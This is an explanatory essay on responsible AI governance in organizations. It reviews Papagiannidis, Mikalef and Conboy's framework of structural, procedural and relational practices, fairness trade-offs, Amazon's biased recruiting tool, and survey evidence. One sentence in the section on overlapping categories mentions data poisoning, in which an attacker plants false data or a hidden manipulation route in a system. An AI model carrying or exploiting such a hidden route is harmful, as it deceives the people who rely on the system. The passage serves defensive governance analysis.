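# Responsible AI Governance in Organizations: The Review by Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy

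## The gap between AI principles and practice, and how the review approached it

Responsible AI is the design and use of artificial intelligence in line with stated principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Responsible AI governance is the practices through which an organization applies those principles when it develops, uses and monitors AI. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) cites one count of more than 80 published guidelines and another of more than 600 pieces of "soft law", meaning rules without legal force. Technology companies, governments, universities and charities wrote these documents, and their lists of principles have become much alike over time. Researchers know far less about what an organization has to change after adopting such a list.

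Emmanouil Papagiannidis, Patrick Mikalef and Kieran Conboy examined that question in *Responsible artificial intelligence governance*, a review article in the June 2025 issue of the *Journal of Strategic Information Systems*. The journal publishes information systems research, which studies how organizations use and manage information technology. Papagiannidis wrote his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, with Mikalef as his main supervisor and Conboy, of the University of Galway, as a co-supervisor. Galway's research portal lists 402 citations of the article, a lot for one published in 2025.

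Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy accept in their abstract that policies, regulations and company frameworks already set out the principles, but they find that an understanding of how to apply them when designing, executing, monitoring and evaluating AI applications is missing. They also describe the existing research as disparate, lacking in cohesion and clarity, and in some cases shallow. They propose a framework that sorts governance into structural, relational and procedural practices and connects these with antecedents and effects. This account is based on the abstract, Papagiannidis's doctoral thesis, *Responsible AI Governance in practice* (2024), and the authors' related papers. The thesis describes the manuscript during its second round of review at the journal, so the published article may differ in its details.

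### Seven principles

Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy use seven principles, taken largely from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission formed. In its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which it presented after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft, the group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy break each principle into narrower sub-requirements, and the table gives one for each principle.

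| Principle | One of its sub-requirements |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Auditability: an assessor can examine the system's algorithms, data and design process |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accessibility: people can use the system whatever their age, gender or abilities |
| Human agency and oversight | Human review: a person can challenge a decision that the system made |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality: the values in a dataset match the true characteristics of whatever they describe |
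| Technical robustness and safety | General safety: a fallback plan exists for failures, such as handing over to a human operator |
| Transparency | Communication: people learn in advance that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental well-being: the system does not damage the environment |

Some of these are close to being instructions. A company can quickly check whether its chatbot tells customers that it is a chatbot. Others leave nearly everything open. Every large model uses energy, for example, but the last row gives no threshold for how much is harmful. To help, the expert group added an assessment list for developers and deployers, which the Commission planned to pilot in the summer of 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy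 AI*. But a checklist question such as "is the system fair?" only helps a team that already knows what to check for.

### What "fair" leaves undecided

Fairness is the clearest example of the difficulty, because simple arithmetic can show the decision that the principle leaves out. Microsoft's version of the principle, which Sadek and colleagues quote, is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications and has 80 interview places. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the job's requirements.

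Three different policies would fit Microsoft's sentence. The company could invite 40 men and 40 women. Both groups then have a 40 percent chance of an interview, so the company passes a test of *disparate impact*, which compares the rates at which groups receive the good outcome. But at least ten of the invited women are unqualified, and at least ten qualified men are not invited. The company could instead invite exactly the 80 qualified people. It then passes a test of *equal opportunity*, which compares the rates only among qualified applicants, because all of them get an interview. But the overall rates are 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women, so the system looks biased on the first test. A third list passes both tests: 40 qualified men, 24 qualified women and 16 unqualified women. Men and women then get 40 places each, and 80 percent of the qualified applicants in each group get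 an interview. But the company has turned away 16 qualified people in favor of 16 unqualified ones, and with these numbers no list of 80 can pass both tests with a smaller swap.

Judgments about who is "qualified" can also be biased. Amazon built a recruiting tool on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men, and in 2015 its own specialists found that the tool discriminated against women applying for technical jobs. Papagiannidis uses this example to argue for responsible AI, but it also matters when choosing a fairness test. If the labels that mark someone as a good candidate come from the same hiring history, a tool that meets the equal opportunity test will still pass on the bias.

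Somebody in the company has to settle this, and often it is an engineer with no training for it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who build AI for a living. In interviews from 2021 through 2025, researchers repeatedly found practitioners who wanted to use fairness software but did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, which left in all the other details that correlate with sex. In another, many participants ran every metric in the toolkit, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In all these cases the principle and the software were in place, but nobody with the authority to do so had decided which kind of unfairness mattered for the system.

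### Why the gap persists

Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy give several reasons why organizations adopt so little of the available guidance. They suggest that some guidelines may be too ambiguous to follow, and others too specific to be practical for many firms. They see a conflict between making a rule abstract enough to cover AI that does not exist yet and making it strict enough that someone can tell whether a firm complies. Enforcement is also weak, because a firm that ignores an ethics code risks some bad press or its standing in a professional body, and neither is usually an immediate threat.

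The last reason he gives is that companies adopt voluntary commitments partly to persuade policymakers that self-governance is enough and binding law unnecessary. His example is the Partnership on AI, an association whose members have included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and IBM. In his view, companies advertise their membership to look committed while they deny the need for stricter legislation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, collects similar warnings from other scholars that a published ethics statement can replace real accountability.

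This is a claim about motives, and membership of an association is weak evidence for it. The claim still matters because it affects the remedy. Better guidelines will help if the problem is bad drafting, but if some firms benefit from vague principles, they will not adopt better ones until a regulator makes them.

Sadek and colleagues arrived at a longer list, and a more organizational one. They searched two computing libraries and Google for criticisms of responsible AI, got 466 results, extracted 13 limitations, and dropped those that were poorly defined or that fewer than ten sources mentioned. Five were left. Their manuscript dates from April 2023, so the list is best read as a picture of the early 2020s:

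- The principles are abstract. In a 2018 experiment, reading a professional code of ethics had virtually no effect on how software engineers and students resolved eleven ethical scenarios.
- Values conflict, both with each other and with the business. Meta promises users "transparency and control", but full control would let people spend less time on the app. What users got was a button marked "Why am I seeing this?"
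- Metrics are lacking. Clicks are easy to count and well-being is not, so teams fall back on speed and accuracy, which can count against the very person who slows down to check for harm.
- The work passes through many hands, from data labellers on short contracts to developers in other countries, and each can take responsibility to be someone else's.
- Few people inside the company push for responsible AI, and those who do often sit in teams outside the development process. Companies mostly react to law and scandal. In one global survey, practitioners ranked the same two principles first across twelve very different uses of AI, privacy and cybersecurity, and both already had legal backing.

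*Unravelling Responsible AI*, a 2025 review of reviews by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, synthesized twelve literature reviews published between 2013 and May 2024, on subjects as varied as dentistry, auditing and chatbots for engineering students. It reports several of the obstacles described earlier. Four of the twelve reviews criticize the growing number of frameworks, and some of these add that the frameworks offer little anyone can act on. One notes that researchers overlook conflicts between principles. Company incentives get much less attention than in Sadek's list, perhaps because so many of the twelve reviews concern a profession or a classroom rather than a firm that sells AI.

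Reyes-Cruz and colleagues add two problems that are in some ways worse. Five of the twelve reviews never define responsible AI, and the rest use "responsible" for anything from legal liability to polite use of a chatbot. The field has also yet to produce evidence that responsible AI brings about the improvements its advocates expect. Treating the five obstacles as obstacles assumes that an organization that overcame them would build better systems, which is plausible, but the twelve reviews do not establish it. There is also no standard for the "actionable" guidance that is so often demanded. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues admit that researchers currently judge by intuition whether guidance is actionable, which makes it hard to test whether any framework meets the demand.

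Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, found much the same in nine reviews. The reviews contained plenty on transparency and accountability, but only a few included concrete mechanisms such as audit procedures or ethics committees, and Ribeiro and colleagues saw a need for empirical validation. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because one person screened the papers, which came from two computing libraries, and one of the nine reviews is also among the twelve. Ribeiro and colleagues rely heavily on that review, a catalogue of responsible AI "patterns".

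The newest objection is to the word "gap" itself. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that it implies finished principles and faulty implementation, while people actually work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users. They interviewed 14 people who build or oversee AI for detecting and preventing human trafficking, a field where hardly anyone lacks ethical commitment. Developers there must decide, for example, which features of an escort advertisement count as signs of trafficking, though the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. This choice of labels looks technical, but it determines who comes under suspicion. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is. Still, the fairness example is similar, and it suggests that some apparent failures to follow a principle occur because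 people don't notice they are making a decision about it.

### How the authors conducted the review

Because the research was scattered and its terms unsettled, Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy chose a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and where the gaps are without pooling results into one estimate. The manuscript's working title in the thesis is still "a systematic literature review", but the methods chapter and the published abstract both use "scoping".

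The authors first wrote a protocol that fixed search terms and sources. For about a month, they searched Google Scholar, Scopus, Business Source Complete and other databases, combining keywords about responsible AI governance with keywords about organizations. They searched the leading journals in their own field separately. They kept English-language journal articles and conference papers from 2010 onward, reasoning that organizations made little significant use of AI before then. They excluded books, dissertations, reports and anything that wasn't peer-reviewed, along with technical studies on topics such as infrastructure or model benchmarking.

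They then filtered the papers by title and by abstract. Two of the authors independently judged whether each remaining paper used appropriate research methods, had credible and well-presented findings, and mattered to the academic community. From the papers that passed, they extracted definitions, methods, theories, levels of analysis and findings into a spreadsheet, and arranged these in a concept matrix, a grid that typically has a row for each paper and a column for each concept. Reading down a column shows who has written about, say, staff training and what they found, while a nearly empty column shows that researchers have neglected a subject.

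The procedure suits the problem described in the abstract. If a literature is scattered and its terms are unclear, a grid like this is a sensible way to find out which practices researchers discuss, what they call them, and what they believe leads to what. It can support a framework by showing that each box has some research behind it, but it cannot show that the practices work. Thirty papers recommending an ethics committee would fill a column even if ethics committees achieved nothing. Two independent judges protect against one person's mistakes, but less well against assumptions they share as members of the same field.

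The exclusions also narrow the review. Much of what organizations do about responsible AI is recorded in company reports, government guidance and technical standards, but the review excluded these except where a peer-reviewed paper discussed them. Leaving out technical studies keeps the focus on management, but choosing between two fairness tests is both a technical and a management decision, and readers who want help with it will have to look elsewhere. The manuscript was already in its second round of peer review when Papagiannidis submitted his thesis in 2024, so unless the researchers repeated the search while revising, the review covers work only up to about 2023. Deng and colleagues counted 49 empirical studies of industry practice from 2024 alone, more than from any earlier year.

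## The framework's parts: antecedents, three kinds of practices, and effects

### From IT governance to AI

The three kinds of practices in *Responsible artificial intelligence governance* come from older research on IT governance, which studies how executives keep a company's technology in line with its business goals. In *An Exploratory Study into the Design of an IT Governance Minimum Baseline*, De Haes and Van Grembergen (2008) used Peterson's 2004 definitions. Structures are formal links between business and IT managers, such as a steering committee. Processes are fixed procedures for making or monitoring technology decisions, such as a scorecard. Relational mechanisms get business and IT managers to cooperate, for example through joint training or shared offices. De Haes and Van Grembergen considered cooperation crucial even in companies that already had suitable committees and procedures,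 presumably because managers can meet regularly and still not understand each other.

Tallon, Ramirez and Short (2013), in *The Information Artifact in IT Governance*, applied the division to information, whereas earlier research had concentrated on hardware, software and networks. They interviewed 37 executives in 30 organizations about how they governed their companies' growing data. They found structural, procedural and relational practices and linked these to antecedents, which speed up or delay adoption, and to effects on firm performance. The framework for responsible AI has the same structure. Mikalef, Boura and colleagues (2018), in *Complementarities Between Information Governance and Big Data Analytics Capabilities on Innovation*, used the division in a survey of 175 chief information officers and IT managers. Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues (2022), in *Toward AI Governance*,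 then applied it to AI at three Norwegian energy companies, and *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (2024) extends it to systems that generate text and images.

This continuity is useful because a company can extend committees and routines it already has. But the older research was mostly about what was good for the company. Tallon and colleagues looked for effects on firm performance, which doesn't measure the harm to someone a faulty system rejects for a job.

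AI also behaves differently from the technology these categories were made for. Schneider, Abraham and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (2020) that ordinary business software changes rarely, because programmers have to write each change. A model gets its behavior from data, and a company may retrain it often. Some systems keep learning while people use them, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did before the company shut it down within hours for inappropriate behavior. An unchanged model can also go wrong through *concept drift*, a change over time in the data or in what counts as a correct answer. For example, a new regulation might make a legal action illegal, or a system designed for adults might attract younger users who behave differently. So an approval given at launch can go out of date even if nobody changes the system.

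A complex model's decisions are also harder to explain. If an ordinary program rejects an applicant, a programmer can look up the rule that caused the rejection. A complex model has no such rule, and the methods for explaining its decisions from outside may not be good enough.

Another issue is who answers for a decision made with AI. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy use the example of software that screens résumés. A company can hold a recruiter responsible for an unfair rejection, but it can't hold the software responsible. They cite the argument that employees should answer for the software's decisions instead. That still leaves open which employee is responsible, since one developed the model, a manager ordered it and a recruiter trusted its score.

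### The definition and its three aims

Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy begin their definition of responsible AI governance with a sentence from Schneider and colleagues, which describes it as the rules, practices and processes ensuring that AI "sustains and extends the organization's strategies and objectives." De Haes and Van Grembergen had defined IT governance in almost the same words. Nothing in Schneider's sentence concerns responsibility, so a company that wanted to screen out older applicants cheaply would satisfy it by building a model that did so.

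The review proposes its own definition of responsible AI governance as a set of practices that document how an organization develops, applies and monitors AI. The definition also includes the rules and authorities by which the organization manages how the AI functions, assures that it is trustworthy, and oversees the whole life cycle of the data and algorithms, including when these pass between firms.

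A system can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. A résumé-screening model trained on biased hiring decisions might function as intended and still not be trustworthy. Another model might be accurate and fair at launch, then become neither after a supplier changes the data. The mention of other firms matters because many companies buy their data or build on models that someone else trained.

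The definition is weaker where it requires the practices to address "all challenges that surround AI," because no organization could show that it had done this. The word "authorities" is more useful because it implies that somebody has the power to act on what the documents record.

### Antecedents

Papagiannidis names three factors that affect responsible AI governance. The first is social norms, society's unwritten expectations about how organizations should behave. Companies adjust to these partly to protect their public image, and he gives Google's framework for responsible AI as an example. The second is a belief inside the organization that AI should serve people's interests and not the other way round. The third is the organization's ability to notice when norms change and adapt its principles quickly. He says celebrities, influencers and social movements may cause such changes.

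All three factors concern why an organization would want to govern its AI more than whether it could. Schneider and colleagues give a more practical list, including support from top management, a budget, technical skill, existing development procedures and legal requirements. Papagiannidis discusses laws and costs elsewhere in the thesis, but a company with good beliefs but no money for testing would do well on his three factors and still release untested models.

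The ability to notice and adapt is also hard to separate from governance itself. It means that someone follows public debate, reports on it and revises the company's rules, which is already a procedural practice. If a researcher measured the ability as a cause and also counted this routine as a practice, the two would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

### The practices

Structural practices define who decides, who is responsible and who has access to data and systems. Schneider and colleagues cite the practice of giving every feature, meaning each piece of information that a model uses, a named owner. They also propose that the people who test a model should be different from those who develop it, as is common for ordinary software, and that a company might appoint an AI risk manager who can veto a release. They admit that nobody has yet verified these proposals.

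Procedural practices are the routines for checking data, evaluating models, monitoring them in use and handling failures. Schneider and colleagues divide them into eight groups, from strategy, policies and standards to contracts and the management of reported problems. A model can fail in circumstances that a person would find easy, so a supplier has reason to state in the contract the conditions under which its system works. Schneider and colleagues found little information on how companies should handle problems with models, as opposed to problems with data.

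The relational practices are training, communication and cooperation between developers, domain experts and outsiders. The training isn't only for engineers. Papagiannidis sees a lack of awareness of AI ethics among managers and staff outside IT, and Schneider and colleagues include employees whose jobs the system will change in the training. Users also need to know what a model can't predict, or they may trust it too much.

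### Expected effects

Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy expect responsible AI governance to improve a company's reputation, reduce its risks and costs, and make it more competitive. They also expect it to benefit society by better protecting privacy and human rights and by helping with global problems such as those addressed by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Including society is a change from Tallon and colleagues, who described effects on the firm.

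Much of the argument depends on legitimacy, the perception that an organization's conduct fits society's norms and expectations. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy describe how a company might lose legitimacy by ignoring norms in its use of AI. The community then withdraws its respect, and critics press governments for restrictions. Customers who find the conduct immoral may also stop buying. Good governance is supposed to prevent this by benefiting the public, which in turn benefits the firm.

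Legitimacy is a perception, and people outside a company rarely see its models, so they judge it by what it publishes and what journalists discover. A firm could therefore gain legitimacy by communicating well without improving any system, or improve a system and gain no legitimacy because nobody hears about it. Benefits to the firm and to society will often coincide, but measuring only the firm's reputation or performance does not show whether the public is better off.

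### An illustration: Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool illustrates how the parts could work together, though this use of the framework is not a finding of the review. Most of what is publicly known about the tool comes from *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. The report does not describe what governance Amazon had in place.

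Amazon's team began in 2014 and built software that gave applicants one to five stars. Goodman's commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, explains that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges. Amazon discovered the problem in 2015 and edited the tool to treat these terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company gave up by early 2017 because it couldn't ensure that the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the tool's results were almost random, so it apparently failed on functioning as well as on trustworthiness.

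Social norms, one of the antecedents, put little pressure on the project at first because it was secret and the public could not object. Pressure could only come from people inside the organization who shared those norms, so the organization's own beliefs matter more for internal tools than for public ones.

Procedural practices could have caught the most obvious fault. Before training, a routine count would have shown that most of the résumés came from men, though this would only have been a warning. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company should assess fairness primarily in the model, because it is hard to predict how biased data will affect it. A tester could take one résumé, delete the word "women's" and score it again. If the score rises from three stars to four, the tool is penalizing the word.

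After Amazon's edit, the tool would pass this test, but other details in a résumé also correlate with sex. To find out whether these lowered women's scores, the tester would have to compare the scores of groups of similarly qualified men and women, and do so again each time the team retrained the model. Without such routines, a company with a responsible manager and well-informed staff could still miss the problem.

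Structural practices determine what happens once the tester has the result. A named person, ideally outside the development team, would have decided in advance how large a difference was acceptable and would have had the power to stop the project. Without that authority, even an excellent test report can have no effect. More than a year seems to have passed between Amazon's discovery and its decision to give up. That may have been a reasonable time to attempt a repair, but one would also expect such a delay if nobody had set a limit.

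Choosing what to test depends on people who know the subject. An engineer may not recognize the names of women's colleges, while a recruiter or a graduate of one would. Recruiters could also have warned the team about the bias in the hiring history. If the engineers never talk to such people, the company may follow its procedure, have a manager approve the result, and still miss every proxy for sex that the engineers had not thought of.

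Even with all three kinds of practices, Amazon might have had the same outcome. If there was no reliable record of which applicants would have made good engineers, no committee or test could have supplied one. In that case, good governance would have meant stopping the project sooner or never starting it. The case also casts doubt on the larger claims about effects. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy warn that neglecting responsible AI governance could endanger an organization's existence, but Amazon kept growing after the story came out.

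### Where the categories overlap

Each practice in the Amazon example fits fairly neatly into one category, but the literature is less consistent. Papagiannidis and colleagues put data quality under procedural practices in their case study, and Papagiannidis does the same in the results chapter of his thesis. In the discussion chapter, he treats it as structural. He is concerned there with data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts false information into the data or plants a hidden way to manipulate the system. He recommends data curation, continuous monitoring and human oversight, which are procedures by most definitions.

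Data quality is not the only subject that moves around:

| Subject | Structural | Procedural | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Papagiannidis, in the thesis discussion | Papagiannidis and colleagues | Papagiannidis and colleagues, for using several data vendors |
| Strategy | Papagiannidis and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues | Mikalef and colleagues |
| Access to data | Papagiannidis and colleagues | Mikalef and colleagues | |
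| Explaining AI decisions | | Papagiannidis, in the thesis discussion | Papagiannidis and colleagues |

Good data needs an owner, a routine check and a conversation with the people who know where the data came from, so an observer could reasonably file it under any of the three kinds of practices. The choice hardly matters for describing what a company does, but it matters somewhat more for a literature review. In a concept matrix like the one behind the review, moving a popular subject such as data quality from one heading to another can make a gap appear or disappear.

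The overlap can change a survey's results. For example, a company might rate itself from 1 to 7 on five questions, giving itself 2 for clear roles, 2 for decision rights, 3 for model testing, 3 for monitoring and 6 for data quality. If the researcher counts data quality as procedural, the company averages 2 on structural practices and 4 on procedural ones, so it looks much weaker on structure. If data quality counts as structural, the same ratings average 3.3 on structural practices and 3 on procedural ones, so the company looks slightly weaker on procedures. Two surveys could therefore disagree about which practices improve performance only because they sorted the questions differently. A single total score would avoid this problem, but it couldn't show which kind of practice improved performance.

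Researchers can reduce the confusion by defining each practice before they ask about it. De Haes and Van Grembergen had to do this in 2008 because many companies used "IT strategy committee" for a group of executives, while in the literature it meant a committee of the board. They gave their expert panel a short definition of every practice and tested the questionnaire on eight people first.

Managers may mistake a label for a complete remedy. One who reads that data quality is structural may appoint a data owner and consider the matter closed, though nobody has checked the data. Schneider and colleagues offer a better arrangement, which separates *what* a company governs (data, models and whole systems) from *how* it governs them (structural, procedural and relational mechanisms). Data quality then becomes a goal for the data, and the manager has to ask who owns the résumés (structural),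 what checks they go through (procedural), and whether anyone has talked to the recruiters (relational).

That works less well for controlling access to data, which is itself a governance practice. Deciding who may see the résumés is structural, and handling each request is procedural, so a manager has to break the task into smaller parts before the categories are a clear guide.

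## What field studies and surveys show about these practices

### Three energy companies

To find out which practices companies use to govern AI, Papagiannidis and colleagues compared three Norwegian energy companies: A, with 200 employees, B, with 530, and C, with 100. All three used AI mainly to forecast energy demand and reduce maintenance costs, and their AI teams had similar experience, which makes the differences between the companies easier to interpret. The researchers interviewed 15 people for about 55 minutes each, and three of the authors coded the transcripts independently. The researchers looked for interviewees in key positions who had helped develop the AI, so their evidence about other employees' reactions is mostly secondhand.

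Many of the procedural practices were meant to keep the systems running. Company A ran its models in the cloud but kept backup versions on local machines, because failures were common and staff needed a forecast every day. It also preferred safer predictions to higher profits. Company C tested its models' outputs automatically and avoided releasing changes just before a big event. All three companies tried to correct faulty data at the source rather than clean it afterward. A firm with no interest in ethics would have good reasons to do all of this. The practices serve the principle of technical robustness but have little bearing on fairness, and the researchers acknowledge that the companies made little use of sensitive data.

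The companies differed more in how they controlled access to data. At Company B, administrators could change anything, and readers could see only the data they needed for their work. At Company C, almost every employee could see customers' personal data while the company was small. As it grew, it set up a privacy team and made employees ask a supervisor for access. Even so, one of its data scientists said that developers could usually get at basically everything. Company A allowed access only through its internal network but never settled who managed the data, so a developer who lost access sometimes had to wait and try again. Naming a data owner would have saved Company A time, apart from any ethical benefit.

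In all three companies, people who knew the energy business led the AI projects. They helped choose the data and judge the results, which the developers could not do as well alone. But a machine learning engineer at Company A said that performance often got much worse when operators changed the model's decisions. This conflicts with the assumption behind human oversight that people will catch the system's mistakes. To find out when its operators help, a company could record each change and compare the result with what the model's decision would have produced.

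Training explained the technology and also addressed employees' fears about it. At Company A, employees thought that AI would replace them, and the chief AI officer held regular meetings to explain why the company still needed their knowledge. At Company B, some people with 20 years of experience resented being told how to do their jobs, and developers spent months explaining what a statistical prediction is. Company C reported no such fear. The researchers suggest this was because it gave new employees long training and because applicants already knew the company relied on AI. If applicants' prior knowledge was the main reason, the training may have made little difference.

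Papagiannidis and colleagues advise companies to explain to employees that AI can't replace their expertise, but this reassurance has to be true. They also advise automating work where the number of employees has to grow in step with the workload, and automating that work lets a company hire fewer people. Employees may accept AI more easily after being reassured, but their acceptance doesn't show that their jobs are safe.

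Staff mostly reported business results, such as lower costs, more flexible systems and an advantage over competitors. One manager at Company B said that a cost of around two million a year had fallen to about ten thousand. The saving came from using AI to detect faults early, and the interviews can't show how much the governance contributed. The researchers would have needed to compare Company B with a similar company that used the same AI with weaker governance. They also did not measure whether customers or the public were better off.

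### Who answers for an automated trade

*Uncovering the dark side of AI-based decision-making* (2023) examines harm more directly. The researchers conducted 14 interviews for this case study of a Norwegian energy trading firm. The firm increasingly used fast AI agents for intraday trading, in which companies buy and sell electricity close to the time of delivery. In his thesis, Papagiannidis summarizes the study and sorts the harms into three groups.

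One group of effects concerns the nature of work. Traders who no longer trade by hand lose their skills and sometimes their interest in the job, and some expected to lose their jobs. The firm wanted to keep some manual trading as a reassurance, but a person who mostly watches a screen may be a poor substitute when the system fails. Another group covers conflicts, such as those between traders who accepted the AI's decisions and traders who thought it ignored parts of the market. Papagiannidis also includes wider effects in this group, such as overconsumption of energy. The last group concerns responsibility and includes unexplained decisions and possible market manipulation.

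The interviewees disagreed about who should answer for the AI's trades. Developers had built the software, but traders were supposed to monitor it. Managers were divided too, and the firm had not defined the roles clearly.

Suppose an AI agent buys electricity at a bad price because a data feed stopped an hour earlier. The trader can say that nothing on the screen showed the data was old. The developer can reply that watching the agent was the trader's job. Both have a point, because the developer controls how the agent behaves but isn't there when it trades, and the trader who is there may not recognize a bad trade until after the loss.

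The firm could settle such cases in advance, for example by making developers responsible for stopping the agent when data is missing, traders for responding to alarms, and a manager for limiting how much the agent can spend. Besides this structural decision, the traders would need a working alarm and enough training to understand it. The firm did build tools that let human controllers evaluate the AI's outputs and decide what to do with them. These tools make it easier to say who is responsible, but only if the controllers have the time and information to disagree with the outputs.

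More recent interviews suggest that the problem is common. For *Strategic Embedding of Responsible AI*, Tomminen, Leppäniemi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 44 senior professionals in several industries between February and December 2025. Their study covers generative AI and AI agents, while the energy companies mostly used narrow forecasting models. The interviewees still wanted people to be responsible. One vice president said, "Ultimately, we ourselves are responsible for what we do." The principle is reasonable, but it would not have settled the traders' dispute, because "we" could mean the developer, the user or the board.

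A director told Tomminen and colleagues that managing AI was difficult because outside partners handled parts of the process. If an outside partner supplied the data feed in the trading example, the firm would also need a contract stating who must report a failure and how quickly.

Otherwise, the interviews fit the framework quite well. The professionals described structural practices (defined roles and limits on the use of personal data) and procedural ones (checks on AI outputs). One consultant described having a second AI agent check an email the first had written, although two agents built on the same model might miss the same mistake. Employee training, which was prominent at the energy companies, is almost absent from the reported findings. The agreement is also not fully independent, because Tomminen and colleagues cite the review by Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy for their definition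 of responsible AI.

### The two surveys

Interviews can show how a practice works in a few companies, but not whether companies with more governance generally do better. Papagiannidis and his co-authors used two surveys to study this. They analyzed both with structural equation modelling, which uses the answers to many questions to score things that are hard to observe directly, such as legitimacy, and then estimates how strongly these scores are related along paths the researchers chose in advance.

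The earlier survey covered 144 Nordic firms. In *From Responsible AI Governance to Competitive Performance* (2022), Papagiannidis and his supervisors report that firms with more responsible AI governance were better at acquiring knowledge and distributing it among their employees. Better knowledge management of this kind was in turn associated with better competitive performance. This is plausible, since a company that documents its models and gets developers to talk to domain experts will probably learn something useful.

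The role of strategy is less clear. The paper's abstract suggests that governance improves knowledge management when it is aligned with the firm's goals, but Papagiannidis writes in his thesis that strategic alignment had no significant effect on knowledge management. He suggests that responsible AI often starts with technical teams, whose work may conflict with senior management's plans. The sample of 144 firms may also have been too small to detect a small effect. The professionals interviewed by Tomminen and colleagues considered alignment with strategy essential, but many of them were executives, who are likely to hold that view.

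The second survey, from a manuscript included in the thesis, had 329 respondents, 158 in the United States and the rest in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Unlike the first survey, it included nobody from the Nordic countries. Respondents rated their companies from 1 to 7 on 87 questions. The table gives the estimated relationships. "Communication" means telling employees and outsiders about the company's responsible use of AI.

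| Relationship | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and performance | 0.549 | Yes |
| Governance and legitimacy | 0.591 | Yes |
| Legitimacy and performance | 0.306 | Yes |
| Communication and legitimacy | 0.336 | Yes |
| Effect of communication on the link between governance and legitimacy | −0.029 | No |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies typically differ. If two companies have equal legitimacy but one scores a standard deviation higher on governance, its predicted performance is 0.549 standard deviations higher. The indirect relationship, through legitimacy, is 0.591 × 0.306, or about 0.18. The two add up to 0.73, so about a quarter of the total relationship runs through legitimacy.

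Papagiannidis expected communication to strengthen the link between governance and legitimacy, but the last row shows that it didn't. In a company with average governance, one more standard deviation of communication is associated with 0.336 more legitimacy. The figure is about 0.31 (0.336 − 0.029) when governance is one standard deviation above average, and about 0.37 when it is one standard deviation below. Communication was therefore associated with about as much extra legitimacy in poorly governed companies as in well-governed ones, which fits the worry that companies can win legitimacy through communication alone.

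But "legitimacy" here means how respondents rated their own company on statements such as "Our company has won social recognition and praise". Nobody asked customers or the public. The legitimacy and performance questions also both cover employee satisfaction, so the two scores would be related to some extent even if legitimacy had no effect on performance.

The survey also can't show which kind of practice matters, because Papagiannidis built the governance score from the seven principles and did not score structural, procedural and relational practices separately. It can't really separate the principles either. Accountability, fairness and transparency each added almost nothing to the score once the other principles were included. They may still matter, because each was strongly correlated with the overall score. Companies that rated themselves highly on one principle tended to do so on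 all of them, perhaps because they were good at everything or because the respondent was generous.

### Why the surveys do not establish cause

The manuscript describes its results as effects of governance, but the answers also fit other explanations. Profitable companies can afford ethics boards and audits, so performance may improve governance. A competent management team might improve both. The same person also answered all the questions, and someone who is proud of the company will probably give it high marks for both governance and profits.

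Statistical significance doesn't rule out any of this. Papagiannidis recalculated the coefficients on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which is a good way to check that a relationship is not a fluke of the sample. But if proud respondents inflate both scores, they will do so in nearly every resample too. The researchers chose the direction of the model's arrows based on theory, and a model with some of them reversed might fit equally well.

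Timing is another difficulty. In the second survey, 59 percent of respondents said their company had used AI for one or two years, and another 11 percent said less than one. That is little time for governance to change a company's reputation and, through it, profits. A company that performed well before it adopted AI would probably still be performing well a year later.

A better design follows companies over time. *Exploring the impact of responsible AI governance on corporate performance* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a group the event did not affect. If profits rise by 5 percent in companies that had to adopt governance rules and by 3 percent in similar companies that did not, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as better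 management, but assumes that their profits would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### The same practices in government

Public agencies are a harder test for the framework. The argument that irresponsible organizations lose customers does not apply to them, because a person who needs welfare benefits usually can't choose another agency. The agency needs some other reason to improve its use of AI, such as a law, a court ruling or public anger.

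Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 empirical studies to find out why the same practice succeeds in one agency and fails in another. They used a realist synthesis, which traces how a measure in a particular setting leads people to respond in a certain way, and what results from that response. Several familiar practices had opposite results:

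| Practice | When it helped | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Clear regulation and enough capacity made agencies more accountable | In a fragmented organization, the audit became a formality |
| Training | Staff learned to interpret AI outputs | Staff relied more on the AI and oversight weakened |
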